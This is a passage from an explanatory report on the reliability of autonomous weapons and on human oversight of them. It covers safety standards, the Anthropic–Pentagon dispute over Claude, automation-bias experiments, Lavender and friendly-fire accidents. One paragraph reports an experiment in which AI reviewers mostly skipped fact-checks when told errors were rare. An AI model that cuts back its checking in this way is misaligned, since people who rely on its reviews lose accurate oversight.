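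The standard instead grades software by the harm it could do and how much control it has. Software is "autonomous" if nothing else could detect a mistake and intervene before an accident, and "semi-autonomous" if an independent safeguard would have time to act. Directive 3000.09 defines these terms differently. A ship's gun in automatic mode could fall into either category, depending on whether the operator's veto would come in time.

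If the software could kill somebody, both categories require the most thorough checks, in which developers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code and then run detailed safety tests. If a person must complete the firing command and the weapon has other independent safeguards, the required checks can drop one level, and developers no longer have to analyse the code. The standard therefore treats human authorisation as only a partial substitute for checking the software.

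Industrial and aviation engineers use numerical limits on how often a system may fail. IEC 61508, an international standard for equipment such as emergency shut-off systems in chemical plants, has four safety integrity levels. Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe limit the rate of failures that would probably destroy an airliner.

| Standard | Lowest level that carries safety requirements | Strictest level |
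|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E, for software | Safety-specific testing | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus detailed safety testing |
| IEC 61508, for equipment that acts only in an emergency | Fails in between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 emergencies | Fails in between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 emergencies |
| IEC 61508, for equipment in constant use | 1 to 10 dangerous failures per million hours | 1 to 10 dangerous failures per billion hours |
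| Airliner certification, for catastrophic failures | Not applicable | About 1 per billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause one |

A missed attack resembles a shut-off valve that fails to close in an emergency. A gun that stopped 99% of missiles would reach only the lowest of the four industrial levels, although a navy would be very pleased with that performance. A wrongful engagement is more like a control that moves when it should not, and engineers limit how often that may happen per hour. If the gun's radar follows 100 harmless objects an hour and wrongly flags 0.1% of them as threats, it will make one such error every ten hours on average, which is 100 million times the aviation limit.

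Testing alone cannot establish a failure rate as low as the aviation limit. By the rule of three, it would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and add independent backups. If two channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This estimate is valid only if the channels fail independently, so a fault in software that both run can make it meaningless. For software, aviation and industrial standards rely mainly on disciplined development, as the military standard does.

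Even the strictest of these standards would leave part of the problem with weapons unsolved, because they deal mainly with equipment that does not work as designed. A gun can apply its engagement criteria perfectly and still fire at a friendly jet that meets them. The directive defines failure more broadly, to include "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", but such situations are the hardest to quantify.

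### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons, which led to a dispute partly about how reliable an AI must be for that use. Claude is a large language model, a kind of AI that learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and can do many tasks its developers did not program individually. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

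Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Amodei allowed that such weapons might yet prove critical to national defence, and noted that the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable. In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), Amodei said nobody had found a technical solution to a "basic unpredictability" in AI models. The statement made a separate argument about oversight, which better test results would not answer.

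Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made most of the Pentagon's case. The directive makes the holder of his post responsible for reliability thresholds. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports his example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond. Michael said a human operator might be unable to pick out the target, while an automatic response would carry little risk because it would happen in space. He also gave the example of a laser that shoots down drones while the soldiers on a base are asleep. He said Anthropic offered exceptions for such cases, but the Pentagon could not predict every use it would need over the next 20 years. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

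Michael also said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. A defence official gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) a similar account of Amodei's answer to a question about a nuclear missile. Anthropic has disputed parts of Michael's version of the talks, and the court found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policies. If the Pentagon did have to call, its objection was strong, because the call would use up much of the 90 seconds and the person who answered would know less about the missile than the officer calling.

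Both sides could be right about reliability, because they were mostly discussing different weapons. In Michael's missile example, q is high, since very few harmless objects in space are on course to hit the United States, and d is also high. The expected-loss rule would therefore favour automatic fire even with fairly unreliable software. Amodei's claim covered fully autonomous weapons in general, including those that search for targets among civilians, where q may be low and a person may have minutes to decide. The missile example does not help justify those weapons, and the unpredictability of language models in general does not show that Claude would fail at one narrow task. Neither Amodei's statement nor Michael's reported remarks included an error rate for any task. Ordinary software may be enough for firing at a fast object on a collision course.

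Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said, according to AP, that the department did not want to use AI for "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", which Anthropic refused to support. But the Pentagon would not accept a supplier deciding which lawful uses were ready. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) describes the company's stance as based more on ethical and legal principle than on technical performance. That description fits the restriction on surveillance better than the one on weapons. In an email to Michael that the court quotes, Amodei said the proposed limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

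The Pentagon then used the argument about reliability against Anthropic. In the memorandum justifying the company's designation as a supply-chain risk, Michael warned that Claude was a "black box" whose performance could drift as Anthropic introduced new data, and that Anthropic might disable or alter it during a war. The court found that Anthropic could not disable or alter a deployed Claude model. The model does not change after deployment, and the company cannot access it. To update it, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test with realistic prompts before anyone uses it in operations. On 27 August the court ruled the designation unlawful, noting that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

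A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a different law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". The dissenting judge thought the law was meant for deception and sabotage, not for a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

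The appeals court had a point about new versions that applies to every supplier, although neither ruling depended on whether Claude could be trusted to fire a weapon. A military that insists on the newest model keeps replacing the model it has tested with an untested one. This also limits what anyone can conclude from Amodei's statement, which concerned the models of February 2026. Anthropic announced a newer model, Mythos, in April, and the older models' error rates, whether high or low, would not apply to it.

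The Pentagon's January strategy asserts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. This amounts to assuming that the left side of the expected-loss rule is larger than the right for the whole department, without values for either. The assumption is plausible for missile defence but much less so for a drone that hunts vehicles near a town.

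NSPM-11's restrictions on suppliers could also slow the correction of errors. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, a company needs the government's approval even to modify a system that troops depend on. This protects a crew from losing its software in the middle of an attack, but a company that discovers a dangerous fault in a deployed model must get that approval before it can fix the model or withdraw it.

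## Testing whether a human reviewer improves the decision

The expected-loss rule requires a value for s, the share of wrongful engagements that a human reviewer would stop. The earlier examples assumed 0.5. Experiments on human reviewers imply values from about 0.2 to about 0.9, depending on the reviewers and their working conditions.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an officer's screen shows a red symbol marked "hostile" and nothing else. The officer cannot tell a correct label from a wrong one, so any refusals are effectively random. Refusing one recommendation in ten would stop 10% of the wrongful engagements, but it would also block 10% of the shots at real missiles. In the expected-loss rule, s and d are then equal and cancel out, so automatic fire has the lower expected loss if:

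q·L(missed) > (1 − q)·L(wrongful)

The same condition determines whether firing at every flagged object is better than leaving the weapon off. A reviewer who sees only the machine's conclusion is never the best option, because whenever such a reviewer improves on automatic fire, switching the weapon off would be better still.

To do better than chance, the reviewer needs independent information, or at least the raw data behind the label, and the time and skill to use it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check, and that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often.

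Finally, the reviewer has to be free to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. An officer who can approve by pressing one button but must justify every refusal in writing has a similar reason to approve. The American instruction to record refused counter-drone requests as a "risk of inaction" could have the same effect.

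### Experiments on identifying targets

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task a little like an air-defence officer's. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

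Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice would have contradicted them about half the time, so they probably switched in nearly half of the disagreements. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI.

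However, switching was not necessarily a mistake, because half the advice was right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing may reasonably follow an adviser described as thoroughly tested. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who defers to a machine than of how much harm deferring does.

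*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier sample, using the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the aircraft could settle the answer. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. The paper also gives lower figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, which apparently include rounds in which the AI was right.

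Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested, while civilians barely distinguished between the two. This suggests that training might teach officers to trust a machine in proportion to the evidence for it, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of West Point's training from its choice of students, and the civilians took the test three years before the cadets. The calculation also seems to count cadets who had already made the same mistake as the AI as having resisted its advice, so cadets would probably stop fewer than 92% of bad recommendations.

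*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much more deference in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images in about five seconds, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say from memory which it had carried. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

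| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could be wrong, yet those in the second experiment rated its ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 on average and their own 2.9. They had also committed to an answer before hearing the robot's, so making a reviewer decide first does not by itself prevent deference.

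The participants could not look at the symbol again, so they had only a fading memory of it to weigh against the robot's opinion. The cadets in the easier rounds had usable visual evidence, which may explain part of the difference. Holbrook and colleagues warn that their task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying targets.

### Reviewers who know the job

Many experiments on automation bias use people with no expertise and little reason to be careful. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from an online marketplace, who gain by finishing quickly. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing tasks that matched their normal work.

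Expertise does not always stop reviewers from accepting an automated system's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. All of them could see the mammograms, so access to the evidence did not ensure that they used it.

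Two studies from 2026 are more encouraging. One, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, is a randomised trial in which cardiologists supervised a medical AI called AMIE. The cardiologists reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of its responses. The researchers found that the cardiologists caught most of the AI's false statements, and that the cardiologists and the AI together made fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% figure comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it would leave out any errors they missed.

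*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for checking the paperwork in debt lawsuits that the defendant has not answered. Reviewers who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and made 62% fewer errors when checking the balance of the debt. They were also faster on most checks. The tool cited its evidence, so reviewers could check a suggestion against the relevant document instead of searching the whole file.

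Involving a person may make the result worse in some tasks. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The evidence favours letting the model answer alone for that task, although written cases leave out what a doctor might notice by examining the patient.

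Laboratory tasks can make trained weapons operators seem better or worse at reviewing decisions than they are. A real officer may know that a damaged aircraft is due back, which no experiment of this kind allows for. But the officer may also be exhausted or frightened, and may have a commander who dislikes refusals. Patriot crews came to trust their system through training and their army's culture, which a twelve-minute survey cannot reproduce.

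Experimenters also make the machine err far more often than an armed force would tolerate, because otherwise they would have few errors to study. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), whose reviewers were apparently AI models, 30% of the drafts under review contained an error. The reviewers looked up no facts in 29 of 40 reviews when told the error rate was 3%, but looked up facts in every review when told the true rate. If people respond similarly, operators who have seen months of correct recommendations will check less than participants in an experiment.

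Operators' own accounts are also weak evidence. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, participants often questioned a robot adviser's moral authority, and none described following it blindly. The radiologists in Dratsch's study might well have said the same, so it is safer to measure what reviewers do than to rely on what they say.

### Lavender

The best-known allegation of superficial review in war concerns Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the news site Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. A human officer still had to authorise each strike.

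According to these sources, analysts checked several hundred of Lavender's selections about two weeks into the war and found that 90% were correctly linked to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and that he had "zero added value as a human".

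If Lavender was wrong about 10% of the 37,000 people it marked, it marked about 3,700 by mistake. The check would catch a woman using a militant's phone, but not his brother using it. For men whom Lavender had wrongly marked, s would have been about zero. The 10% is also uncertain, because the same officer said the army attacked people with lower scores on days with too few targets, and those people were presumably more likely to be civilians.

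The Israeli military, the IDF, rejected this account. It said it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said IDF directives required analysts to examine every target independently.

A Washington Post investigation in December 2024 supported parts of both accounts. People familiar with Lavender told the newspaper that it did score people by how likely they were to belong to militant groups. Vetting its recommendations and those of another system took between three minutes and five hours, which contradicts any claim that every check took seconds. But the number of human intelligence sources required fell from two to one at the start of the war, and one person said that at times the only check was that the target was male. Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation when they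 say that reports of reviews lasting seconds are probably incorrect, but it does not rule out such reviews in some units.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot establish how accurate these reports are unless the IDF gives full access to its systems. There is fairly good evidence that review was sometimes minimal, but much weaker evidence of how often. A written rule requiring independent examination is compatible with minimal review being either rare or common.

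The time pressure also differed from that on a warship. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock. If each had worked about ten 12-hour shifts on nothing else, they could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 people. +972's sources attributed much of the hurry to commanders who kept demanding more targets.

Better identity checks would not have resolved every objection. Two of +972's sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The IDF said it assessed the expected civilian harm separately for each target. If the sources are right, a reviewer could have correctly confirmed a man's identity and still approved an attack that killed his family.

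### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An armed force can measure what its reviewers add by giving them a mix of recommendations it knows to be right or wrong. Testers then record the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers stop, the share of right ones they refuse, and the time they take. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that both shares are necessary. Reviewers may be too cautious, and *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance on AI to be more common than over-reliance.

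For example, suppose a navy tests three ways of reviewing a ship's recommendations to fire. Each arrangement faces the same 1,000 simulated recommendations, of which 800 are right and 200 are planted errors. The results are invented:

| What the reviewer does | Typical time | Wrong recommendations stopped | Right ones refused | Right ones approved too late | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
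| Sees only the word "hostile" | 4 seconds | 10 | 40 | 0 | −30 |
| Sees the label, radar data and flight schedules | 12 seconds | 120 | 24 | 16 | +80 |
| Identifies the object from the same data before seeing the label | 25 seconds | 150 | 24 | 160 | −34 |

The net benefit is the number of wrongful engagements prevented minus the number of real attacks let through, which treats the two as equally harmful. Reviewers who identify the object for themselves catch the most errors, but their delay makes them worse than having no reviewer. Against slow drones, when no reviewer would be late, this arrangement would be the best of the three, with a net benefit of 126. A navy might therefore use different procedures for different threats.

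Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of how often reviewers stop them. If reviewers stop 120 out of 200, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate is about 53% to 67%. If they stop 12 out of 20, it is about 36% to 81%. Testing 40 officers five times each is also more informative than testing one officer 200 times, because officers differ.

A test in which a fifth of the recommendations are wrong will probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because people are more likely to miss errors that are rare. A more realistic test would plant a few errors in otherwise ordinary shifts without warning the reviewers. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. On a warship, the crew would first need to disconnect the firing circuit, which might reveal the test. The planted errors should also resemble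 real errors in the software's recommendations, because reviewers who catch obvious mistakes may still miss subtle ones.

### What else the person may be for

Many governments require human review without evidence that it improves decisions. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. Green's larger complaint is that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. An agency can answer doubts about its software by pointing to the official who approves each decision, and can blame that official when the software is wrong. Green would require agencies to justify using the software at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

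The argument applies well to Lavender if +972's account is right, because the approving officer gave the appearance of a safeguard. This does not mean human review is always harmful. The debt-case reviewers caught more errors when they had good tools, and Green's proposal allows oversight that has passed a test.

Catching errors may not be the person's only purpose. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles, which can overlap:

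- correcting the system's errors and biases, and adapting its decisions to the situation;
- acting as a backup when the system fails;
- giving reasons for a decision;
- protecting the dignity of the person it affects;
- being accountable for it;
- standing in for human values, or as proof that somebody has done something;
- slowing the process down;
- keeping a human job in existence;
- connecting the system with the people who use it.

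A planted-error test measures the corrective role but is of little use for assessing most of the others. A ship's officer who is poor at spotting misidentified tracks might still be good at shutting down a gun that has plainly malfunctioned. The roles can also conflict. Slowing the process down is useful when a strike can wait until tomorrow but dangerous when a missile is seven seconds away. An officer who is there to take responsibility but cannot detect errors may take the blame for mistakes that nobody in that position could have prevented. Crootof and colleagues therefore want policymakers to decide which role the person should serve and then regulate the person and machine together, including the working conditions.

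### Remove the reviewer, improve the review, or leave the system off

People draw three incompatible conclusions from evidence that human review is weak. Some would remove the reviewer because the reviewer adds little but delay. Others would give the reviewer better information and more time. Critics of the system may conclude that nobody should use it, because the safeguard meant to make it acceptable does not work.

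Which of these is right depends partly on how often the machine's recommendations are correct. Suppose the navy chooses the 12-second procedure, which stops 60% of wrong recommendations and loses 5% of right ones. Suppose also that every approved shot at a real threat succeeds if it is in time, that the ship has no other defence, and that the two kinds of error are equally harmful. For every 1,000 recommendations, the total number of wrongful engagements and missed attacks would be:

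| Share of recommendations that are right | Automatic fire | 12-second review | System switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 68 | 950 |
| 80% | 200 | 120 | 800 |
| 20% | 800 | 330 | 200 |

The same reviewers should be removed in the first case and kept in the second, and in the third there should be no system for them to review. The case for removing them therefore needs evidence of how the machine performs alone, as well as evidence that people review it badly. Anyone proposing a better review has to show that it works under realistic pressure, and anyone proposing to switch the system off has to compare it with what would replace it. For Lavender, the alternative was the older process of cross-checking evidence on each suspect, which was slower and presumably also made mistakes.

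Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues for keeping human judgment in close combat despite having made a serious error. In August 2009 he was leading an American Ranger platoon through a long firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they shot at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

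Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But he argues that a child crouching by the road in a street might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and that a soldier can use the context to infer what the child intends. He thinks software can calculate probabilities but cannot judge, and that more data will not change this.

Ramos's own case is awkward for the argument, because a trained human with several sources of information made the wrong judgment. But it does not support removing the person either, since a machine relying on the same reports might also have fired. Ramos thinks an AI that pointed out contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome. The machine would then check the human's decision, which reverses the usual arrangement. An army could test his claim about judgment by showing the same ambiguous street scenes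 to soldiers, to software, and to the two working together, then counting the civilians each would have shot and the attackers each would have missed.

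## What accidents show about automatic and human firing decisions

Ramos authorised the shots that wounded his own Rangers, and automatic weapons have also hit the wrong targets. Inquiries into such accidents reveal details that an experiment cannot, such as which equipment had broken that day and who had failed to pass on a message.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their equipment sent the aircraft a friend-or-foe query and received no reply, so they fired, killing both airmen.

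The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that several safeguards had failed at once. The engagement criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough for a descending jet to meet them. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used simpler unencrypted codes, but the battery had not loaded them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about nearby air traffic. The inquiry describes the battery as "autonomous", meaning that it was cut off from its headquarters.

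According to the inquiry's summary, the missile crew fired at the Tornado within their rules of engagement, though the incident often appears in lists of deaths caused by automatic weapons. The summary does not give the engagement mode. The board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the crew had been trained to engage early and trust the system, so if they did approve the shot, their approval added no safeguard.

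After this accident, commanders put the launchers of their automatic batteries on standby because they wanted a second check before a battery fired. On 2 April, radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to be readied, which caused the system to fire. Hawley explains that the interceptor's seeker searched for the missile, found none, and locked onto a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died (The Register, 2004).

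An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, because the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, identified three general failings. The encrypted friend-or-foe system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot, Aegis and the radar aircraft shared too little information. Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", which suited a heavy missile attack but not a war in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. The board wanted operators to have more control. But it judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since the batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas, and none did damage.

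Hawley traces the crews' trust in the system to the 1991 Gulf War. The Army was delighted with Patriot after the war, despite anecdotal reports that automatic mode had nearly shot down friendly aircraft. He warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper, but the Army then used less experienced crews and trained them for less time, mostly with rote drills. A general later described an operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

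After 2003 the Army taught crews to question the computer's classification, but it did not lengthen training much. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley is defending his own earlier advice, but he gave that advice 11 years before the accidents, so it was not hindsight.

### Two accidents with guns

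On 25 February 1991, Iraq fired an anti-ship missile towards the American battleship USS Missouri, which launched chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses a missile's radar. The frigate USS Jarrett was two or three miles away with its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. According to the Pentagon, the gun fixed on the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died. A British destroyer shot down the missile.

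In October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun swung out of its firing arc during an exercise at Lohatla, a South African army training ground. It fired along a line of other guns and killed nine soldiers. The gun could work under computer control, and early press reports suggested a software fault. The defence ministry later blamed a small pin that had sheared and let the gun turn freely. Accounts also disagree about whether the crew was operating the gun manually. If the ministry was right, the accident is evidence about the gun's mechanical design and provides little evidence about automatic target selection.

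### Shots that people decided to fire

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that the Iranian air force also used. A sailor associated the airliner with a military code, probably from another aircraft on the runway, and others reported that it was descending towards the ship. The ship's Aegis system had recorded a climbing aircraft that was transmitting a civil code. The captain authorised the shot a little under four minutes after learning of the possible threat.

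The Navy's inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress had probably led the crew to misread its data. A rule limiting automatic fire to fast objects just above the sea would have excluded an airliner thousands of metres up. But a captain who expected an attack by fighter aircraft might have written a broader rule.

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, and all 176 people aboard died. Iran was expecting an American attack but had left its airspace open. Its investigators said the unit had failed to realign its radar after moving, leaving it off by more than 100 degrees, so the departing airliner seemed to be approaching the city. The operator could not reach his command centre and fired without the approval he needed. An Iranian commander said he had ten seconds to decide. Iran was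 investigating its own armed forces, and Canada, which had lost many citizens, complained that Iran's account left out the role of senior officials.

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The strike group had been fighting off Houthi drones and missiles, and the Gettysburg's crew thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation. The ship's friend-or-foe equipment was not working, and the sailors on watch did not know it. The data link that shared aircraft positions had been unreliable for weeks. The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land.

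The ship's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles, and the captain decided to fire. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. About a minute later, a second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain, an officer who could have ordered a cease-fire, did not order one for almost five minutes.

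The crew of the Navy cruiser Gettysburg mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles and fired on them, though nobody died. The investigators concluded that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the mistake, as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They also thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the mistake to too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning sailors who challenge a bad decision. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

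### Cases still under investigation

An Azerbaijan Airlines airliner crashed in Kazakhstan on 25 December 2024, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. Kazakhstan's investigators said in an interim report that parts of a warhead had presumably damaged the plane, but they could not establish where the warhead came from (OC Media, *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*). President Putin accepted Russian responsibility in October 2025. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin admits Russian responsibility for causing AZAL plane crash in Aktau* (2025) also mentions a leaked note in which a Russian captain supposedly said he had passed on the order to fire. If the note is genuine, people made the decision to fire in this case too. The investigation was still open in May 2026 (Caucasian Knot, *Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport has not closed its investigation*,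 2026).

The war with Iran has added two more cases. On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es, and all six crew members survived. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests a ground-based missile battery. But sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible, though no official finding has confirmed this. If they are right, the shootdowns are evidence about a pilot's judgment, not about automatic air defences.

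On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after another American aircraft fired on the jet. The preliminary statement did not explain the mistake. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon will now call such events "Incorrect Targeting" instead of "friendly fire". The new term fits these cases better than it fits Lohatla, where the gun may not have been aiming at anything.

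| Case | Mode | What the system reported | What people did | Time to decide | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Missouri, 1991 | Automatic | Chaff as a target | Left the gun on automatic near another ship | Probably seconds | 0 |
| Tornado, 2003 | Heavily automated, but the crew launched | An anti-radiation missile | Trusted the classification | About 1 minute | 2 |
| F/A-18, Iraq, 2003 | Automatic, with launchers on standby | A ballistic missile that did not exist | Ordered the launchers to ready | Not published | 1 |
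| Lohatla, 2007 | Disputed | Unclear | Were carrying out a firing exercise | None once the gun swung | 9 |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Human authorisation | A climbing aircraft with a civil code | Reported a descending fighter | Just under 4 minutes | 290 |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Human decision, without the required approval | An aircraft on the wrong heading | Fired after failing to reach the command centre | About 10 seconds, according to Iran | 176 |
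| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Human authorisation | Unknown aircraft, later taken for missiles | Fired twice and were slow to stop | Enough, according to the Navy | 0 |
| Azerbaijan Airlines, 2024 | Apparently a human order | Not published | Reportedly passed on an order to fire | Not published | 38 |
| Three F-15Es, Kuwait, 2026 | Reportedly a pilot's decision | Not published | Reportedly fired from a fighter | Not published | 0 |
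| F-16, Hormuz, 2026 | Not published | Not published | Fired from another American aircraft | Not published | 0 |

### What could have prevented them

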